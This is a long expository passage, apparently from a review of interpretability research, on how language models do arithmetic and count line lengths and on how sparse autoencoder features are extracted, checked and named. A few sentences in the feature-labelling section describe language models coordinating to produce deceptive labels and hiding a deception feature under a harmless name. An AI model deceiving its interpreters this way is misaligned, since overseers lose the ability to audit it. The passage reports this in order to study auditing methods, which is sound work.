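Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two sizes of Llama 3. They concluded that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late MLP layer were enough to do the arithmetic. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, so it responds to 226 − 68 and slightly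 raises the score of 158. Others might respond when both numbers are odd. No single neuron determines the answer, but many neurons each slightly raise the correct answer's score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and could match 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Viewed alone, a neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 is a heuristic, but a neuron that takes its input from a circle with period 10 would be expected to respond the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the important neurons in GPT-J as sums of periodic waves, and their formulas preserved about 75% of the performance. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves that earlier researchers found as part of a more complex mechanism. As with the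 permutation networks, researchers can agree about most individual neurons and still disagree about the algorithm those neurons implement together.

A third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced how a larger and more capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable approximation built from 30 million features, and followed which features influenced which. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another finds the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. An interpreter who knew people well might have been misled into looking for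 that method, while one who knew only mathematics would not have expected it.

But even this feature is active outside arithmetic problems, including in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. The model finds the year by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that handles two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A human-blind interpreter could identify the addition and predict the effect of the swap. It would also see that something had supplied a number close to 1960, but it would need text access to learn that the number reflected when a journal began.

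All these experiments rely on knowing which tokens are numbers and what order they come in. An interpreter with numbers-only access would have to work this out first. This might be possible, because GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly along a line, and the interpreter could try to read the order from that line.

### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts them well must predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Suppose the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin", with the space before it, brings the total to 46 and fits, while "aluminum" brings it to 51 and must go on the next line. The model receives token numbers rather than characters, so it must have learned how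 long each token is.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the early layers add up these lengths and represent the total as a position on a curve. The curve for totals from 1 to 150 lies almost entirely within six dimensions of the residual stream. A second curve represents the width of the line. Attention heads then rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two match best when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many characters remain. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the likely next word.

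To check the curve, the researchers removed the six dimensions, which seriously hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also inserted the average activation for a different total, which changed whether the model broke the line. The computation closely resembles the Clock, since both turn arithmetic into rotation. Nobody had trained this model specifically to count, so the result is good evidence that such geometry is a general solution that doesn't depend on an artificial task.

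They had first used probes and patching to look for the quantities they expected to matter, and made little progress because the model represents slightly different ones. They succeeded after extracting features without specifying in advance what to look for. To see what the features tracked, they still had to know how many characters each token contains, a fact about spelling that a table of token lengths would supply. An interpreter who had no such table and didn't know what a page was might still discover that every token has a size, that the sizes add up until a particular token resets the total, and that this token becomes likely when the next size would take the total past a limit. These findings would describe the algorithm almost completely.

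Smaller models can also break lines, but researchers can't assume they do it equally well or in the same way. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study of openly available models, finds that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### Circuits, methods and general phenomena

Three things might carry over from small models to language models: particular circuits, the methods for finding them, and general facts about how networks store and process information. The evidence is different for each.

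Circuits found in small models carry over in part to language models. Researchers have found induction heads in models of every size they have tested above one layer, and circular representations of numbers appear both in toy networks and in models with billions of parameters. But the importance of a circuit can change with size, as it did for induction heads in few-shot learning, and a language model may use several mechanisms where a small network has one. Anthropic also reports that larger models share more circuitry between languages, so someone who studied only a small model would underestimate how much of a larger one works the same way in English and French. A circuit from a small model is therefore a good hypothesis about a large one, but researchers still have to test it in the large model.

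Methods have carried over better than circuits have. Activation patching works on GPT-J much as it does on a toy network. Anthropic developed its technique for extracting features on a very simple model, and says that applying it to models in regular use was a scientific risk because large models behave differently. It worked, but the results were less complete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the attention patterns as given. In their study of how Claude finds the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the method can't show. In the modular addition network, by contrast, researchers could check an explanation against every possible input.

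The clearest prediction about general phenomena comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress many variables into a few units and then recover them. To see why this can work, suppose a two-dimensional layer has to store five features, in directions 72° apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then measuring along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Neurons that output zero for any measurement up to 0.31 would pick out the right feature. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, each measures only 0.19, while feature 2, which is inactive, measures 0.62. Superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, is therefore useful only when features are rarely active at the same time.

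Most words and topics are absent from most sentences, so if language models behave like the toy networks, they will store features in this way and their individual neurons will respond to unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers find such responses in both neurons and attention heads. The success of feature extraction in large models also supports the prediction, though it doesn't prove that the extracted features are the units the models use.

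Numbers and character counts fit the toy model less well, because their features are not separate. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the number of characters in a line, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55. All ten are pieces of a single curve. The model still has to fit many values into few dimensions while keeping them distinguishable, so the pressure that produces superposition applies here too. But a list of ten features makes one variable look like ten. Gurnee and colleagues could recombine them because they already knew how to measure the variable. They warn that this becomes difficult for more complex concepts, which are harder to measure than the length of a line.

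## Extracting features without labelling them

Researchers found Claude's character-counting curve only after extracting features without deciding in advance what to look for. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If training one requires no human concepts, an interpreter who doesn't know those concepts could decompose a language model as well as anyone else, but would still have to find out whether the model uses the resulting features.

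### How a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE has an encoder, which converts an activation vector x into a list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which converts z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the decoder adds up these directions, each weighted by how active its feature is. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. The dictionary has many more features than x has numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 times as many, or 73,728 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

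Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any one input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

Suppose x has two numbers, the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the encoder scores x by its dot product with each direction. For x = (3, 4.5), the scores are 3, 4.5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4. The SAE keeps only the third feature, and the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The reconstruction error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. Training changes the weights slightly to reduce this error, then repeats the process on more activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE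 on activations from 500 million tokens.

None of these formulas refers to a concept, and an interpreter with access only to the numbers could run the whole procedure. Human knowledge enters through the text, which people wrote and selected. Because the loss is averaged over this text, common patterns count for more than rare ones.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how much this matters by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. All the SAEs had the right dictionary size and sparsity. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which applies the sparsity limit to a whole batch rather than to each activation, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200, even though its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers then made some directions far more common than others, as in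 real models. All four kinds of SAE now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE with a good reconstruction score could therefore still miss something that matters for safety if the model rarely computes it on the training text.

### Different runs find different features

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an SAE against. But if an SAE finds the model's own units, a second SAE trained on the same data should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for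 directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from separate training runs shared only 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched with it in the other run had a similarity of just 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words.

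The overlap also depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an activity penalty shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with such a penalty had reported over 90% overlap. But overlap does not show that the features are correct, since two runs with the same bias could produce the same error.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing stable features also hurt GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

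However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. The SAEs seem to have divided the same region differently, much as differently rotated axes can describe the same plane. An interpreter could discover this by comparing lists of numbers, and would then have good reason to study an unstable region as a whole and to distrust the individual directions inside it.

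### No single correct dictionary

The size of the dictionary also changes what an SAE finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller ones). They tested completeness by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If these features were only finer versions of ones the smaller SAE already had, adding them should make the reconstruction worse, because the same information would appear twice. Many did make it worse, but features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve it, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

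A larger SAE can also create a problem by learning separate features for combinations of simpler ones. In the example above, suppose the direction (1, 0) represents blue, (0, 1) represents square, and x = (3, 4). The first two features reconstruct x perfectly with a total activity of 3 + 4 = 7. The third feature, (0.6, 0.8), does so alone with an activity of 5. An SAE with an activity penalty will therefore tend to learn a separate feature for "blue square", although it adds no information. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough SAE could learn nine combinations instead of six simple features.

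Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second SAE computes this split without labels, but a person has to interpret the parts to see that they fit Einstein.

They recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible if the researcher can define the task and recognize success, but less helpful to an auditor looking for a hidden objective that nobody has described yet.

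### Comparisons with random features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well an SAE scores when it has learned hardly any features. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

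On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAEs came close to normal ones on every standard test. One explained 79% of the variance, and its normal counterpart explained 85%. When one language model wrote descriptions of features and another used them to predict where the features were active, soft-frozen features scored 0.88 and normal ones 0.90. The two kinds of SAE also had similar results when recognizing concepts such as sentiment from a single feature, and when editing one fact about a city without changing others.

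These numbers don't show that random features are as good as learned ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction starts out nearly at right angles to any particular true feature, but the soft-frozen rule would still let it turn until its similarity to that feature was about 0.6. The fully frozen versions, which could not turn this way, were clearly worse at reconstruction and explained about 60% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. The criticism is still serious. Three of the four tests use human concepts, and those three separated learned features from nearly random ones no better than reconstruction did, so an interpreter who understood people would have had the same problem.

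One can randomize the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on reconstruction and on automatic descriptions as features from the trained models. A random network still gives different tokens different vectors, and the tokens come from text that people wrote, so a feature can have a sensible description because of patterns in the text even if the model has learned nothing from them. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with a randomized model, which a human-blind interpreter could do for any test it can run.

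### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

An SAE approximates the vectors that a network produces, while parameter decomposition splits up the weights that produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which treats the weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of component vectors. Training aims to make each component as simple as possible and to minimise the number needed for each input.

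Every component in this method is as large as the whole network, so the memory cost is high. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces it by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ U_1 · V_1ᵀ + U_2 · V_2ᵀ + …

Each piece measures its input along one direction, V, and writes the result along another, U. For example, a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and triples the second splits into one piece that doubles and one that triples. For the input (5, 0), the tripling piece outputs zero, so deleting it doesn't change the answer. For (5, 1), both pieces are needed.

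A good decomposition should let us delete any combination of unneeded pieces without damaging the output. Suppose a decomposition added two large pieces that cancel exactly. Deleting both would change nothing, so they might look like parts that this input doesn't use, but deleting only one would ruin the output and reveal that the pair was an artefact. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tries random combinations of deletions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes other researchers' attempts to split gradients, which record how a small change in each weight would affect the output.

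Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces they found in attention layers spread across several heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only fragments of them. For example, two pieces work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also report that their method splits one feature into several less than activation-based methods do. They edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions.

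This training also uses no concept labels. Success is measured against the model's own output, although someone still has to supply the text. The researchers used human concepts when they described the pieces and when they decided to edit emotions. The main doubt about the method is whether it scales, since a model with 67 million parameters is tiny compared with current chatbots. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that the method assumes "ground truth" mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

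### Reading features from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, leave the language model's weights whole and use them to interpret the features of existing SAEs. They do this without reading the passages in which a feature is active. Instead, they multiply the feature's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token:

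output scores = normalize(decoder direction) · W_U

A high score for a token means the feature directly makes that token more likely. Multiplying the feature's encoder direction by the embedding matrix shows which tokens tend to activate it. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" and its equivalents in several languages.

To count such features, they took the ten highest-scoring tokens and checked how similar their spellings and embeddings were. They also used the entropy of the top 100 to check whether the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. A feature counted as semantic if it passed all three tests. On the output side, an average of 24.01% of features across layers passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B.

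The figure of about a quarter depends on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose. None of the three measures has a natural cutoff, so they inspected features by hand and set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. About 50% of Gemma's features passed with the loosest cutoffs they tried, and about 10% with the strictest. The pattern across layers depended much less on the cutoffs. In Gemma, more features passed in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that respond to particular input tokens were common only in early layers, while those that promote particular output tokens became common only later. Liu and Deng attribute this difference between the models to Gemma's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, whereas Llama uses separate matrices.

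They then asked the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct whether each feature's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with their classification at κ = 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the sample included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, in equal numbers. Features with mixed results are probably the hardest to judge, so κ could be considerably lower for a typical set of features.

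To test for causal effects, Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic features per layer, one at a time, and measured the change in the score of the token that each should promote most. For comparison, they also removed a control feature for each one. The control had failed all three tests, but it was active at the same place in the same prompt and had a decoder vector of about the same length. Across 16 layers of two models, the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and at most 0.13 for controls.

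This is good evidence that a prediction from the weights holds when the model runs. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because Liu and Deng measured the token that the semantic feature points towards, and had no reason to expect the control to affect it. Only the original reading of the features works without prompts. The experiment needed them, and Liu and Deng took them from a public database of passages that strongly activate each feature.

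A human-blind interpreter could calculate the output scores, the similarity of embeddings and the entropy from token numbers alone. To calculate the similarity of spelling, which depends on how many letters must change to turn one token into another, it would also need a table of spellings, but it would not have to know what the words meant. "Trust" becomes "distrust" with three added letters out of eight, a similarity of 1 − 3/8 = 0.63, while "cold" and "ice" have a similarity of 0. But Liu and Deng chose the spelling test because it reflects what people expect of related words, and their manual inspection and the language model's judgements both involved reading the words.

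The three-quarters of features that don't promote a coherent set of words may still be meaningful. A feature for deception might well promote many unrelated words, depending on the lie. Liu and Deng suggest that many features instead affect later computation inside the model, and they tested this by calculating how each feature would change the queries and keys of the next attention layer. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features would direct nearly all of at least one head's attention to ten or fewer other features, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing such a feature typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a control did. This analysis doesn't depend on what tokens mean, so it suits an interpreter who doesn't know human concepts better than the search for coherent words does.

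### Which checks need meaning

The table lists what an interpreter needs for each way of checking features.

| Check | What the interpreter needs |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Activations |
| Whether features reappear in new runs | Weights of several SAEs |
| Adding features from a larger SAE | Activations and the weights of both SAEs |
| Deleting unneeded pieces of the weights | The model and sequences of token numbers |
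| Effect on the next layer's attention | Weights, plus token numbers for the causal test |
| Similarity of the promoted tokens' spelling | A table of spellings |
| Accuracy of a written description | Text access |
| Activation on new, similar text | Text access |
| Recognizing a concept from one feature | Label access |
| Editing one fact and not others | Facts that people have sorted by type |

Costa and Tolooshams (2026) add another numerical check in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. They measure how much two features interfere by multiplying the overlap of their directions by the average product of their activations, so two features that point in similar directions but are never active together get a score of zero.

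Numerical checks are a poor guide to whether people will understand a feature. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs for image models. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with an interpretability score that the team had validated in a user study. This matters less for a human-blind interpreter, whose purpose is to identify the parts a network uses, whether or not people would find them natural.

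An interpreter that sees only token numbers needs to know whether a feature is active everywhere it should be, and the lack of text makes this harder to check. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages that activate a feature, had it write similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. This didn't require a description of the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages. Human judges who didn't know where the passages came from rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for genuine examples. Larger sparse autoencoders did worse on average. A feature that seems to detect harmful requests may therefore miss many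 of them, and an interpreter without the text couldn't tell which ones.

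## Who supplies the meaning of a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each feature a number and a direction, but not a name. Feature 9463 in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B responds to coffee, but nobody could learn that from the formulas that produced it. SAEs can have hundreds of thousands of features, far more than people can inspect, so researchers usually have a language model name them. This saves labour, but the names still depend on human knowledge, because the language model learned what coffee is from text that people wrote.

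### How a language model names a feature

The process starts with passages in which the feature is active, taken from a large collection of text. One language model, the explainer, reads these passages and describes what they have in common. For feature 9463, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote "mentions of coffee and related terms". Another model, the scorer, then uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. The closer its predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores.

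Many researchers now use simpler tests. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) uses three. On each, guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect description would score 1. In the detection test, the scorer sees passages that activate the feature mixed with random ones, and decides which fit the description. In the fuzzing test, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those words activate the feature or were chosen at random. The embedding test replaces the scorer with a separate network that turns the description and the passages into vectors. Its score is the chance that an activating passage lies closer to the description than a random passage does.

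Every step after the first depends on knowledge of human language, even if no person ever reads any of this. The explainer has to identify what "espresso" and "cappuccino" have in common, and the scorer has to recognize a drink that the description doesn't mention. Even the network in the embedding test learned from human text which sentences are similar in meaning.

An interpreter with numbers-only access could still list the tokens that activate a feature, predict its activity on new sequences and score those predictions in the same way. This would work for a feature that activates on a single token. But *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that feature 9463 is also active on German and Japanese text about coffee. The interpreter would see these words only as more numbers on its list, and would struggle to predict which token in a fourth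 language would also activate the feature.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether the name fit the feature. They wrote sentences at four levels of closeness to coffee, from quantum physics to a creamy cappuccino, and the feature's activation rose with each level. When they amplified the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. The name is a good but imperfect guide to what the feature does, since the feature doesn't activate on "portafilter" or "ristretto".

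### Names that don't fit

Another feature, in layer 29 of the same model, is labelled "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that it responds to the letters "coff", so it is also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco responds to other words that contain "mor".

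An interpreter given only token numbers would have listed the tokens without making this mistake, because the numbers don't show that most of the tokens concern a drink. It would also have missed the spelling that the tokens have in common.

Automatic scores can easily miss this kind of error. Suppose that 97 of 100 activating passages are about coffee and three are about coffins, and that the scorer has to separate them from 100 random passages. With the description "references to coffee", it would get only the three coffin passages wrong and score 197 out of 200. Random passages rarely test the edge of a concept, so somebody has to think of testing passages about coffins.

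A label can also be too narrow. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that is just as active when a photographer sets the exposure of a camera. They acknowledge that the problem might lie in the feature rather than the label, since the feature could be a mixture of several concepts.

Other labels are too broad. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new passages to test whether features responded to them. At first they included each feature's automatically generated description in the instructions, but the resulting passages activated the feature less often than passages written from examples alone. The researchers attributed this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise.

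The choice of examples can also mislead the explainer. An explainer given only the passages with the highest activations may describe the feature's strongest response and miss a different pattern at lower levels. Kim and colleagues therefore divided each feature's passages into four groups by activation strength and took five from each.

Tian and colleagues found that a correct description of a feature's examples doesn't guarantee that the feature will respond to other text that fits the description. They tested only the more reliable features, having set aside 79% of the original 10,000 because those were too rare or often stopped responding when their own examples were shortened to about 20 tokens.

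### How often the names fail

Ronge and colleagues looked at a small number of features, so their examples don't show how common bad labels are. Kim and colleagues tried to estimate this for all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Three language models described every feature. Three researchers experienced in interpretability then spent about two hours each comparing descriptions with passages, and a classifier extended each researcher's judgements to the features he or she hadn't seen.

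By this estimate, 45% to 51% of the features had good descriptions. For another 43% to 46%, the researchers could find no pattern in the passages. Only 5% to 9% had a clear pattern, in spelling or context, that the explainers missed. If the estimate is right, better explainers would fix only a small share of the failures, because most failures come from the features themselves.

A few features had flaws that their descriptions did not reveal. One responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both features had reasonable descriptions, and a researcher had to compare them to see that the boundary between them was arbitrary.

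The percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the researchers' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this set, while the classifier's extensions of those judgements scored 0.23 to 0.29. The set contains many unusually hard features, which makes the scores look worse, but they are still too low to rely on the category of any particular feature.

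With the classifier's help, the researchers recognized 67% to 87% of the features with no clear pattern. Sorting features by their automatic scores alone recognized only 10% of them and put 58% among the well-explained features. Apparently, a language model can write a description that another language model scores highly even when people see no clear pattern.

The labelling model may also mislead people on purpose. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues (2025) in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. A model that knows enough about people to recognise a feature that represents deception also knows enough to give it a harmless name. Hubinger wanted to avoid a similar danger by using an AI trained only on science and mathematics.

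One way to avoid the labelling model is to start from people's annotations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. For each attribute that people had marked in a set of pictures, such as a bird's striped belly, they looked for the group of features that best matched it. They then made pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Unlike the existing scores they tried, their score reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. But the method needs labels, so, like probing, it can only test for concepts that people have already labelled.

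### Reading activations as words

Names for features can also come from the model's own vocabulary. As described above, Liu and Deng multiplied a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the feature promotes. Applying the same multiplication to the model's activations is called the logit lens. It works well near the end of a model but less well in earlier layers, where the same concept may lie along a different direction.

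Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

token scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. Each entry of J_ℓ measures how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the layer-ℓ vector increases slightly. Averaging over 1,000 prompts keeps what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, and removes most of what is specific to a single prompt.

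The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers, although the model never wrote it. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

The lens is calculated from effects on output, so some agreement between its lists and the model's words is built in. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether the directions it finds matter more than others. They asked Claude to think of a sport, and the list showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, Claude said it had thought of rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

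They then obtained a vector for each concept without the lens, by taking the model's activation when asked about the concept and subtracting its average activation for other concepts. They split this vector into a part that 16 of the lens's directions could express and a remainder. The first part contained 6% to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%.

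This is strong evidence that the directions control what the model reports, but the model also does a lot that it doesn't report. If the researchers replace the Spanish direction with the French one while the model reads a Spanish passage, it reports that the passage is in French but continues it in Spanish. The count of characters in a line, which the model needs for placing line breaks, normally doesn't appear in the lists unless someone asks the model to count. An auditor who read only these lists would probably have missed the counting mechanism, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could escape notice in the same way if training had made it automatic.

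The lens also has no single label for a concept that takes more than one token. "Prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that the model reads) shows up as two separate words, which the reader has to put together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and some lists make no sense to the researchers.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda describes trying to reproduce the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He and two colleagues found a weak but positive effect when they swapped concepts. Their tests with several languages worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because the model was weaker or because they had made a mistake. Nanda expects the lens to be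 good at suggesting hypotheses but less good at confirming them, and to produce many false positives.

An interpreter with access only to numbers could carry out most of this method. It could calculate the matrix, rank the token numbers, swap one direction for another and check that the output changes to match. But it would not know what the directions meant. When Claude read fabricated search results, the ranked lists included "fake" and "fraud", and only someone who knows these words would see why they matter.

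Activation oracles go further and answer questions about an activation in full sentences. An oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its input. It learns from examples that pair activations with questions and correct answers, so people, or models that learned from people, have supplied the concepts in advance. According to Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, the method extends the earlier LatentQA to about a million training examples. The larger training set helped oracles handle unfamiliar questions and fine-tuned versions of the model they had learned to read. A related method, the predictive concept decoder, first reduces the activations to 16 active concepts and shows the answering model only those, so a reader can trace an answer back to them.

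Researchers check these systems mainly by asking questions whose answers they already know, and they have measured the value of oracles to auditors the same way. Barez objects that a system trained for accurate answers may give explanations that sound right but don't help an expert catch a mistake. Gurnee and colleagues raise the more basic problem that an oracle can make things up. Because it is a fluent language model, it may give a plausible answer based more on the question than on the activations. A list of tokens is harder to read, but a fixed calculation produces it from the activations.

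### Finding the features and judging them

Naming a feature and deciding whether a model should use it are different tasks, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) separated in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and it largely did.

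Software then searched for the SAE features that had the most influence on the classifier. Removing each feature in turn would be slow, so the researchers used an approximation based on gradients:

effect of removing a feature ≈ −(activation of the feature) × (change in the score per unit of activation)

If a feature has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the score for "professor", removing the feature should lower that score by about 1.2. The software calculates the influence of one feature on another in a similar way, which lets it draw the whole circuit.

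Next, a person read the passages that activate each influential feature and judged whether the feature was relevant to the job. They kept features for nursing and marked those for women's names and pronouns as irrelevant. The researchers ablated the irrelevant features, and the classifier became much better at recognizing professions in balanced data, where gender doesn't predict profession. After some retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

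An interpreter without human concepts could have carried out every step except the reading. More mathematics could not have replaced that step, because a feature that tracked gender perfectly would predict the training labels exactly as well as one that tracked profession perfectly. They differ in whether they serve the classifier's purpose, which isn't in the data. With a few labelled biographies of female professors and male nurses, the interpreter could have found the features that misled the classifier, but somebody would have had to decide that it needed those examples.

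Attribution graphs divide the work in a similar way. These are the diagrams that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace how Claude adds 36 and 59. For a single prompt, with the attention patterns held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simply

influence = activation of the first feature × strength of the connection between them

Software calculates this for every pair and removes the connections that hardly matter. The result is often still too large to read, so people group features with similar roles and name the groups. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers combined several features into a group called "Texas". When they replaced its activity with that of a "California" group, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

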